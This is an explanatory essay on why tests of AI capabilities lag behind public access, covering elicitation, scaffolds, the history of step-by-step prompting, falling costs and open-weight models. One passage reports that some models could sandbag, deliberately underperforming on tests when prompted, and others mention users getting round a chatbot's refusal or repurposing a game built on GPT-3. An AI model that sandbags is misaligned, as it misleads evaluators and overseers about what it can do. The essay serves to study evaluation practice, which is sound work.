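# Why tests of AI capabilities lag behind public access, and what the lag does to forecasts of social impact

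## What a capability evaluation is and how its lag is measured

A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, with a stated task, a stated method and a score. AI companies, government institutes, non-profit organisations and university researchers run such tests, some before a system reaches the public and some long afterwards. Companies rely on the results to decide which safeguards a product needs, and governments and forecasters rely on them to estimate how AI will affect work, crime or education. A new ability can reach the public before anyone has published a test of it. The evaluation lag is the time from public access to an ability until the first systematic public measurement of it.

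A chatbot such as ChatGPT is built around a model, a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and turns an input (the prompt) into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system, which adds components such as a chat window or a content filter. Testers need to say whether they tested the model or the system, because the same model can do more in one system than in another.

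### What goes into a test and what comes out

Every evaluation combines a model or system, a task, some effort to get a good performance, and a rule for scoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a typical case. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. To set a baseline, it gave the same questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models scored well below the biologists in 2022, overtook them at the start of 2024, and by 2025 exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%.

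Question sets are among the evaluations that take the fewest resources to run. The institute also sets long written tasks, such as drafting a laboratory protocol. A grading model marks each answer from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. In agent tasks, the model works through a simulated environment, such as a computer network, taking many steps without human guidance. Uplift studies compare people who do a job with AI to people who do it without. In one study, non-experts who used frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

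The date assigned to an ability also depends on which task is used to define it. When the institute tested models on designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use, the models could retrieve the necessary sequences from online databases, even when the instructions did not name them. But they struggled to complete a whole design, for instance because they joined sequences in the wrong order.

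Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's capabilities. It includes writing better prompts, adding tools such as web search, allowing more computing per answer, and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Techniques that make an already trained model more capable are called post-training enhancements, and their effect can be large. One example is a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and split up a job. On SWE-bench, a public set of real software problems, the UK institute compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the strongest models in the best scaffolds built by outsiders. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The difference has since shrunk, and the institute cannot tell whether scaffolds matter less now or the benchmark has become too easy.

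An elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out. Nobody knows how to reduce it to zero. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out, but says there will always be some further way to improve the score. METR (2024), a non-profit testing organisation, recommends a procedure that takes less work. The evaluator tries some basic elicitation, looks at the failures that remain, and distinguishes those that more work would probably fix from the rest. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that an evaluator who mistakes genuine failures for fixable ones will overrate the model.

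Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that testers should assess what a well-resourced user could make such a model do by fine-tuning it, since the developer cannot control what happens to the model after release.

A high score on a sound test is therefore good evidence that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), a post by an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, acknowledges that evaluators have no principled way to quantify how hard they tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

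Capability also differs from propensity, a model's tendency to behave in some way. The UK institute's work on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, illustrates the difference. Some models could sandbag when testers prompted them to, but the institute had found no evidence that any of the systems it had examined, released up to October 2025, tried to do so spontaneously. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and a user who gets round the refusal obtains that ability. Evaluation lag concerns capabilities, so it runs from the day something became possible for the public, even if it rarely happens.

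### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models and usually publish some results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a release. Evaluators told NPR that developers can give few details of how they reached those results (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). The field outside the companies is small, and one estimate in the same article puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

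The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, established in 2023, that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It was long called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page now uses that name, abbreviated to CAISSI. The new name matches a September 2026 order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, and is not evidence of how capable the tested systems are. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier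 AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, it added agreements with those three companies in May 2026 that cover tests before and after release. It also assesses models that are already public, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) focuses on how well AI systems act on their own. NPR reports that, by METR's own disclosure, it gets access to unreleased models and free use of companies' products, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies. University researchers also build tests, and they publish much of the open literature. Those without an agreement with a developer can't start testing a model until the day it is released, so their results almost always come after public access.

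### Six dates in the life of an ability

Between the training of a model and its effects on society lie several events that are easy to run together:

1. The model exists, and the developer's staff can use it. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public, so this date can fall well before release.
2. The public gets access to the ability, at a price that ordinary users can pay.
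3. Someone notices the ability.
4. Someone runs a systematic test of it.
5. The result of a test becomes public.
6. Social effects appear.

Real cases may not follow this order. Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its public release. Harm or benefit can also begin before any testing. Test results can remain unpublished for a long time. AISI has run evaluations since November 2023, and its first public analysis of the trends drew on two years of them.

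The access date is when the public first gains access to an ability, which may be later than the model's release. If a model can do a job only with a scaffold that appears five months after release, the access date for that ability is the date the scaffold appears.

Evaluation lag is the difference between two of the six dates:

**evaluation lag = date of first systematic public measurement − date of public access**

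The lag is positive when the public can use an ability before anyone publishes a measurement of it, zero when both happen on the same day, and negative when a developer or an outside tester publishes a measurement first. An early test does not make the lag negative if its results stay private.

The measured lag depends heavily on which start and end dates are chosen, as an invented example shows. A company trains a model that can turn photographs of receipts into a correct tax return. Training ends on 3 February 2025. The company offers the model on a plan costing $200 a month from 1 April and adds it to the free plan on 1 July. On 9 August a user posts about the tax returns. A university group completes a test on 10 October, posts a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) on 1 December, and publishes the journal version on 1 June 2026. The table gives the number of days between each possible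 start and end.

| Start of the count (invented dates) | Test complete, 10 Oct 2025 | Preprint, 1 Dec 2025 | Journal version, 1 Jun 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training ends, 3 Feb 2025 | 249 | 301 | 483 |
| $200 plan, 1 Apr 2025 | 192 | 244 | 426 |
| Free plan, 1 Jul 2025 | 101 | 153 | 335 |
| User notices the ability, 9 Aug 2025 | 62 | 114 | 296 |

A figure for evaluation lag means little without the two dates it is measured between. For the same model and the same test, the lag ranges from 62 to 483 days depending on which dates are used. Under the definition above, it is 153 days, from the free plan to the preprint. Someone who thinks ordinary users can pay $200 a month would start from that plan and get 244 days, and people can reasonably disagree about this. The choice of start date can even change the sign. If the company had published its own scored test on 15 June 2025, the lag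 would be minus 16 days counted from the free plan and plus 75 days counted from the $200 plan.

Weak elicitation also makes the end date ambiguous. Suppose the university group had typed a single plain prompt and reported 10% success, while users with a receipt-scanning tool were getting 70%. The preprint would end the lag for the bare model, but the lag for the model with its tool, which is what people were using, would continue until somebody tested that combination. Other abilities have had no public test at all, so only their minimum lag is known, and it grows by a day every day. An average over completed cases leaves these abilities out, so it tends to be too short.

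### Access and adoption

Access means people can use an ability at a price they can afford. Adoption means people and organisations use it regularly in their work or daily lives, which may happen years later or never. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%.

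Those figures count users of AI systems in general. Someone who uses a chatbot only for recipes has adopted the chatbot but not its ability to help with tax returns, even though they have access to it. When a company adds a new ability to a product with hundreds of millions of users, access to that ability can therefore jump overnight while its adoption starts from zero. Evaluation lag starts at access because that is when use becomes possible. Many social effects, such as changes in employment, depend on how far adoption has gone, so a long lag does not by itself imply that a large effect went unnoticed.

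### What "evaluation gap" means

Writers use a similar term, "evaluation gap", in several senses. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it mainly means that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. One study cited in the report fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. In one passage, the report widens the term to include the difficulty of producing evidence that is both timely and reliable, which is closer to evaluation lag. The 2025 edition, which Open Philanthropy quotes in a critique of capability testing, used the term for the immaturity of evaluation methods. *A five step roadmap to closing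 the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, follows the 2026 usage.

In its post on the "evals gap", Apollo Research warns that the quality and quantity of tests needed for rigorous statements about safety could outpace the tests that exist. *Frontier Lag* attributes a different idea to the post, that models which fail a bare test often succeed with better tools and scaffolding. This is the elicitation gap, though Apollo does discuss elicitation as one of several unsolved problems.

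Evaluation lag is a length of time, and it can be short even when the other gaps are wide. A company that publishes a poor test on release day has a lag of zero but may have learned little about how its customers will use the model. The shortage that worries Apollo Research is more closely tied to delay. If no suitable test exists when the public gets access, someone has to build one, and Apollo says a single good suite can take a small research team months of full-time work. That work can't start until someone thinks to test for the ability.

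## Why abilities are found only after a model is released

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and abilities such as translation or arithmetic develop as by-products. They then have to test the model on different tasks to find out what it can do, and they may release it before anyone has tried most of the tasks it could do.

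*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) gave the first full account of this problem, bringing together points that other researchers had made separately. It argues that the overall performance of large models is predictable, but their specific abilities are not.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It falls predictably, along a curve known as a scaling law, as developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power together. The curve has held over several orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate a larger model's loss, and the cost of reaching it, before training starts. Average performance across many tasks also tends to improve. Ganguli and colleagues think this predictability makes large models a less risky investment and so encourages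 companies to build and release them quickly.

Performance on a single task can jump sharply as a model gets larger. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 in several sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher model made a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and language understanding. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would give 25%, and the full version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting performance on a single task to predicting the weather on a given day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average.

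Some researchers think such jumps are largely an artefact of the scoring. A test of addition usually gives credit only when every digit is right. Suppose the answer has three digits and the model's mistakes on them are independent. A model that gets each digit right 43% of the time gets the whole sum right 8% of the time (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43). On these assumptions, GPT-3's scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%, which is a much steadier climb. Someone who had tracked per-digit accuracy might have predicted the ability.

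This explanation fits addition better than it fits Gopher's result, because an MMLU question requires only one choice. But the model still gets no credit until the right option becomes its first choice, so steady progress towards that point could stay hidden. The dispute matters more to forecasters than to users. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so a useful ability can appear suddenly even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

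Sudden jumps in ability mainly make it hard to predict what a model will do before it is trained. Once it has been trained, testers can give it arithmetic problems, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Abilities stay hidden in a finished model because people can type anything into it, and testers can't try every possible input.

### Searching one prompt at a time

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, was an early example. Its makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject they liked. Ganguli and colleagues point out that players gained unintended access to everything GPT-3 could do through a product that seemed to have one purpose.

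Researchers tested language models on an ability nobody had set out to build. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each person would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool. When the descriptions included race, the model was also more skewed than COMPAS towards wrongly predicting that Black defendants would reoffend. The researchers believe nobody should use a language model for this job. They chose it to show how a harmful ability can develop without anyone noticing, and they expect large models have many others.

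A simple formula shows why a large public finds things that a test team misses. Let p be the share of all the prompts people might write that would reveal some ability. The chance that a single prompt misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So the chance that at least one prompt reveals the ability is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

As an illustration, suppose one prompt in 100,000 would reveal a particular ability. A team of 20 testers who write 100 prompts each would have 2,000 tries and about a 2% chance of finding it. If 100,000 users write ten prompts each, they would have a million tries and a chance above 99.99%. To reach a 95% chance, the team would need about 300,000 prompts, or 150 times as many as it wrote.

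The formula assumes that prompts are independent draws from the same pool, which is never quite true. Testers on one team often work from a shared plan. If their 2,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 ideas, they may have little more than 50 independent tries, which would lower their chance of finding the ability to about 0.05%. Users repeat each other too, and even a million requests for recipes would show little about a model's ability in tax law.

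Expertise reduces the number of prompts needed to find an ability. A chemist who suspects that a model can plan a synthesis will write prompts that test for it. If one in 100 of her prompts would reveal the ability, 300 of them give her a 95% chance of finding it. A small team can therefore do very well on abilities it already has in mind, and the public's larger numbers help most with abilities that nobody suspects. The formula also doesn't account for users who get a remarkable answer but may not realise that it is remarkable, or may not tell anyone.

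Repeated tries at the same problem aren't independent either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem, although a run ended early if the model kept giving the same answer. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, resubmitting raised the success rate by 6.4 percentage points, and 90% of that gain came within three submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, the gain was 17.3 points, and 90% of it came within 12 or 13 submissions. The gains tail off probably because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to keep misunderstanding it. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a model would eventually solve almost any problem it had some chance of solving.

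### How users found step-by-step prompting

The best-documented case of a late discovery is step-by-step prompting, or having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The discovery began when the public first got access to GPT-3. OpenAI offered the model to selected users through an API, which lets other software send it prompts, and everyone else could use it through the game AI Dungeon. In August 2020, a commenter in the MetaFilter forum thread *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020) recommended the game's premium version to anyone who wanted to experiment with GPT-3. It cost $10 a month, with a free week for new users.

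These users soon found abilities that OpenAI had not advertised. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, records in *GPT 3*, a long page of experiments, that a user called Sharif Shameem got the model to write working code for web pages from plain descriptions of the buttons he wanted. Another user found that it could match emoji with plausible colour codes. OpenAI's staff had also been surprised. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research. During training, the company discovered that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python code. It learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a company has to deploy a model "to a million people" before it discovers some of the model's abilities.

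GPT-3 was known to be weak at arithmetic, and it failed most multiplication problems when asked for the answer directly. According to Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, users of the API and of AI Dungeon discovered in July 2020 that the same model could often solve such a problem if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through it one step at a time.

Gwern's explanation is that GPT-3 has no working memory apart from the text in front of it, so it can only guess when it has to answer at once. Writing down intermediate results gives it something to work from. Gwern adds that smaller steps are easier to get right, and that small improvements per step compound. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem about 60% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves it 95% of the time.

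Getting these results took patience. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers through AI Dungeon. The user asked the model how to break the task down, then ran two copies of it, one to pick out the next number and one to keep a running total. The model still made mistakes with large sums. The user thought any patient person could reproduce the results in an hour, but a reader who tried got a muddled reply and asked whether a tutorial existed. One participant in the discussion admitted almost quitting several times before finding prompts that worked.

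Nobody had yet measured anything systematically. The early posts each describe a few attempts, often chosen because they were impressive. Academic groups came to the idea later under other names. In 2021, Nye and colleagues published a version in which the model wrote its intermediate results on a "scratchpad". In 2022, Wei and colleagues published tests of what they called chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared the scores with and without the examples. On two sets of mathematical word problems, adding the examples raised the scores of the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The gains on other mathematics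 tests were smaller.

Another 2022 paper, whose abstract appears in *Impact of let's think step by step is all you need*, used no worked examples. It reported that adding the words "Let's think step by step" before each answer was enough to make large models decent reasoners. So a phrase that anyone could have typed in 2020 brought out the ability in at least some models. Researchers still had no theory of which prompts would work. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes writing such prompts as more an art than a science.

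Matuschak's *Chain-of-thought reasoning* counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper. Counting from public access in July 2020 makes the evaluation lag slightly shorter, and taking the scratchpad paper as the first systematic measurement shortens it further. The lag was more than a year on any of these counts.

It isn't clear that the researchers got the idea from the players. Showing your working is an obvious thing to try on a mathematics problem, and laboratories may have come to it independently once they had models large enough to benefit. This affects who deserves the credit, but not the length of the lag. The case shows that a test is limited by the techniques known when it is run, and that a released model can become more useful without any change to the model itself. Matuschak draws a stronger conclusion, that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's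 capabilities reliably before release, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

### What people can add to a finished model

Step-by-step prompting is one of many post-training enhancements. Davidson and colleagues sort them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data. Solution choice means generating many answers and picking the best. Data enhancements produce better examples for fine-tuning.

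These techniques improve different tasks by different amounts, so Davidson and colleagues convert the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 40% on a test, and 55% with some enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need an amount of training computing C′ to reach 55%, the gain is C′ divided by C. A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the computing.

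Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. One example of each type shows how the costs vary.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
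| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which explores and revises several lines of attack | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80× |
| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1× |

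Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost about $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.01% of that would cost $5,000, plus staff time. Thousands of organisations could afford to improve a model like GPT-4, though very few could train one. So even a developer that tests its model carefully before release can't be sure the result will still hold after outsiders have worked on it.

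The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers instead of running experiments, and could often calculate only a minimum. A technique that brings a large gain on one test may bring none on another. Toolformer, for example, could use a translation system but didn't get noticeably better at translation. The unit also can't be used when the plain model can't do the task at all, as with an agent built on GPT-4 that searched the web, planned chemical experiments and ran them on laboratory robots.

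The figures are also dated, since they describe models from about 2020 to 2023. Even within that period, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought in more recent models. According to Gwern, training on written-out reasoning had become standard by 2023. If a developer has already trained a model to reason this way, users don't need to discover the technique themselves.

### Whether users still have much to find

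Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the view that this problem has largely gone away for some tasks, but contradict it for others. The view is reasonable because developers know about prompting, tools and scaffolds, and have strong commercial reasons to get the most out of their own models. If they now do so before release, users should find little that is new.

Scaffolds can still make a large difference. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve searching the web and reading files. He had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. As predicted, GPT-5.5's accuracy differed little between its best and worst scaffolds, by 4 percentage points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. But the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, also a leading model, varied by 28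 points on the harder tasks. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

The 28-point difference excludes attempts that a software fault spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those count as failures. Opus's weakest scaffold on the harder tasks also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. To save money, Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes, which most people who use these models for hard tasks would leave on. He also cites a larger difference in an older model, from an earlier forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

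Giving a model more computing power for each answer can also help. McFadyen and colleagues tested six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than testers normally allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
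| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests are weak evidence that little remains to be found, because testers already give models large budgets for them and the study less than doubled those budgets. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench is better evidence, since a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right, even if it later submitted a different answer. A user without the answer key wouldn't always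 know which submission to believe.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that the problem can grow as models improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra tokens sooner than most of the newer ones. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. A test that keeps the same small token budget could therefore miss more of what each new model can do.

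Other research suggests that software scaffolds help stronger models less. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, mostly to help them keep track of what different people in a story know and believe. The weaker models improved a great deal. As the model inside the scaffold got stronger, it made fewer mistakes that a scaffold could correct, and a badly chosen scaffold could make right answers wrong. This fits the UK institute's finding that the advantage of the best outside scaffolds on software problems has shrunk since late 2024.

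Developers could try to train the benefit of a scaffold into the model, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested how far this can go by training "student" models to imitate a "teacher" model working inside a scaffold. Students the same size as the teacher never quite matched it. Larger students, simpler scaffolds and longer written reasoning narrowed the difference and sometimes closed it. So a developer can build some of what outsiders invent into a model, but the model may need to be bigger or slower.

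All of these experiments apply known techniques to tasks that somebody has already written down. They can show how much a typical test underrates a model at mathematics or programming, but not how many abilities are like JavaScript in 2020, which nobody at OpenAI had thought to check. To measure that, someone would have to compare the abilities users report after a release with what the developer had already tested, and none of these studies did so. For well-studied work such as programming, I expect users to find fewer surprises than they did with GPT-3. I have much less reason to expect that for unusual tasks, or for tools that don't exist yet.

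Some abilities that testers miss are also too expensive for most users at first. A model that can solve a problem only after using 10 million tokens has that ability on the day of its release, but few people will pay for that many tokens to get one answer until the price falls.

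## How new abilities become cheap and widely available

Developers learn to train models with a given ability for less money, which lets more organisations build such models. The price of running the models also falls, which lets more people use them.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examined the cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips did more calculations per dollar, and better methods needed fewer calculations. Pilz and colleagues combine the two improvements into one relationship:

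**performance = A(H(spending))**

Better hardware gives developers more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms give them more performance per calculation. As both improve, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, which is called the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount as before also gets a better model, which is called the performance effect. Both happen at once, so a small company may be able to build last year's best model just as the largest company builds a better one.

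Suppose an ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and that a second company can spend $5 million and a university group $50,000. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the second company could train a model with the ability after about 20 months, and the university group after a little over four years. If chips also doubled their calculations per dollar every two years, the delays would shrink to about 17 months and three and a half years. By the time the second company catches up, the first company can spend $100 million on a model that would have cost $2 billion at the start.

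The developers that spend the most usually reach new abilities first. Their lead can grow, because they raise their spending and keep some of their methods secret. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. But the lead shrinks where there is little left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and extra spending now barely improves on that. Some important abilities also come from small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

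The first developer to build a model with a new ability may not be the first to notice it, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. Other developers can also reproduce an ability without noticing it. If they train a model with similar overall performance, it may well have many of the same undocumented abilities, so an ability can spread for months before anyone knows to test for it.

### How fast the price of use falls

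Most people pay a developer to run a model rather than training one themselves, usually at a price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the underlying study found prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance.

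An answer can cost more even when the price per token falls. If the price falls to a tenth but a new model writes 20 times as many tokens before it answers, the answer costs twice as much. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability. DeepSeek cost more than twice as much per input token but less per output token. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's total cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, depending on the benchmark.

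*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the cost of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price, with prices from April 2024 to October 2025. It excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a budget-conscious buyer would ignore that model.

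This is much slower than the fastest per-token estimates, partly because it includes the extra tokens that newer models use. The data also start a year later, after any steep early falls, and cover many more models. The rate depended heavily on how good a model the buyer wanted. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost of a score in the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of a score in the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. For software problems, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 price points and couldn't rule out that the cost hadn't fallen.

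The table applies these rates to a task that costs $100 today.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.7 times | $59 | $35 |
| 5 times | $20 | $4 |
| 10 times | $10 | $1 |
| 31 times | $3.20 | $0.10 |

Ordinary users who would pay $20 for the task get access after a year if its price falls by a factor of 5 each year, and after about eight months if it falls by a factor of 10.

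Zhu found a much slower decline. His index of price per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). One reason is that the index covers the whole market, not just the cheapest model at each level of capability. But the price of the cheapest models above a fixed level also fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, so the index's broader coverage can't explain the whole difference. The studies also cover different periods and set different performance levels.

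Almost all of the price decline came from new models. Existing models got only about 7% cheaper a year, so customers who didn't switch would have saved little. Half of the index's fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. A forecaster who assumes a smooth decline could therefore be wrong by many months about when an ability becomes affordable. The cheap version is also usually a different model from the one testers first examined, and two models with the same benchmark score may differ in ways the benchmark doesn't measure.

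Zhu's data can't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. He reported a result in the first version of his paper, from August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. The main difficulty is that he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. He also cites an Epoch study by Emberson and Roodman, which estimates that the cost of tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on that study's cost frontier, so they neither support nor contradict the estimate. A yearly fall of 5- to 10-fold is probably the better guide for someone who wants the cheapest way to get one particular result, while Zhu's index is more informative about prices across the market.

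### How far open-weight models trail

An ability becomes harder to control once an open-weight model has it. Estimates of how long it takes for a new ability to reach open-weight models range from a few months to about a year.

| Comparison | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---:|
| Best open-weight models, ECI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, ECI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose | spring 2026 | 2 months |
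| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's benchmarks | May 2026 | 8 months |
| Best models that run on one consumer graphics card | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

The first two rows use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and counted the days since the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average was four months, slightly longer than Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025.

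CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The method gives each model a capability and each task a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the record of successes and failures:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))**

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored models on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, and a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so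 GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's reported results put its model level with American models about two months old. CAISI's tests showed little difference in mathematics, where both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on all three benchmarks. But on PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model for public benchmarks, whose questions may also leak into its training data, but they can't easily tune it for a test they have never seen.

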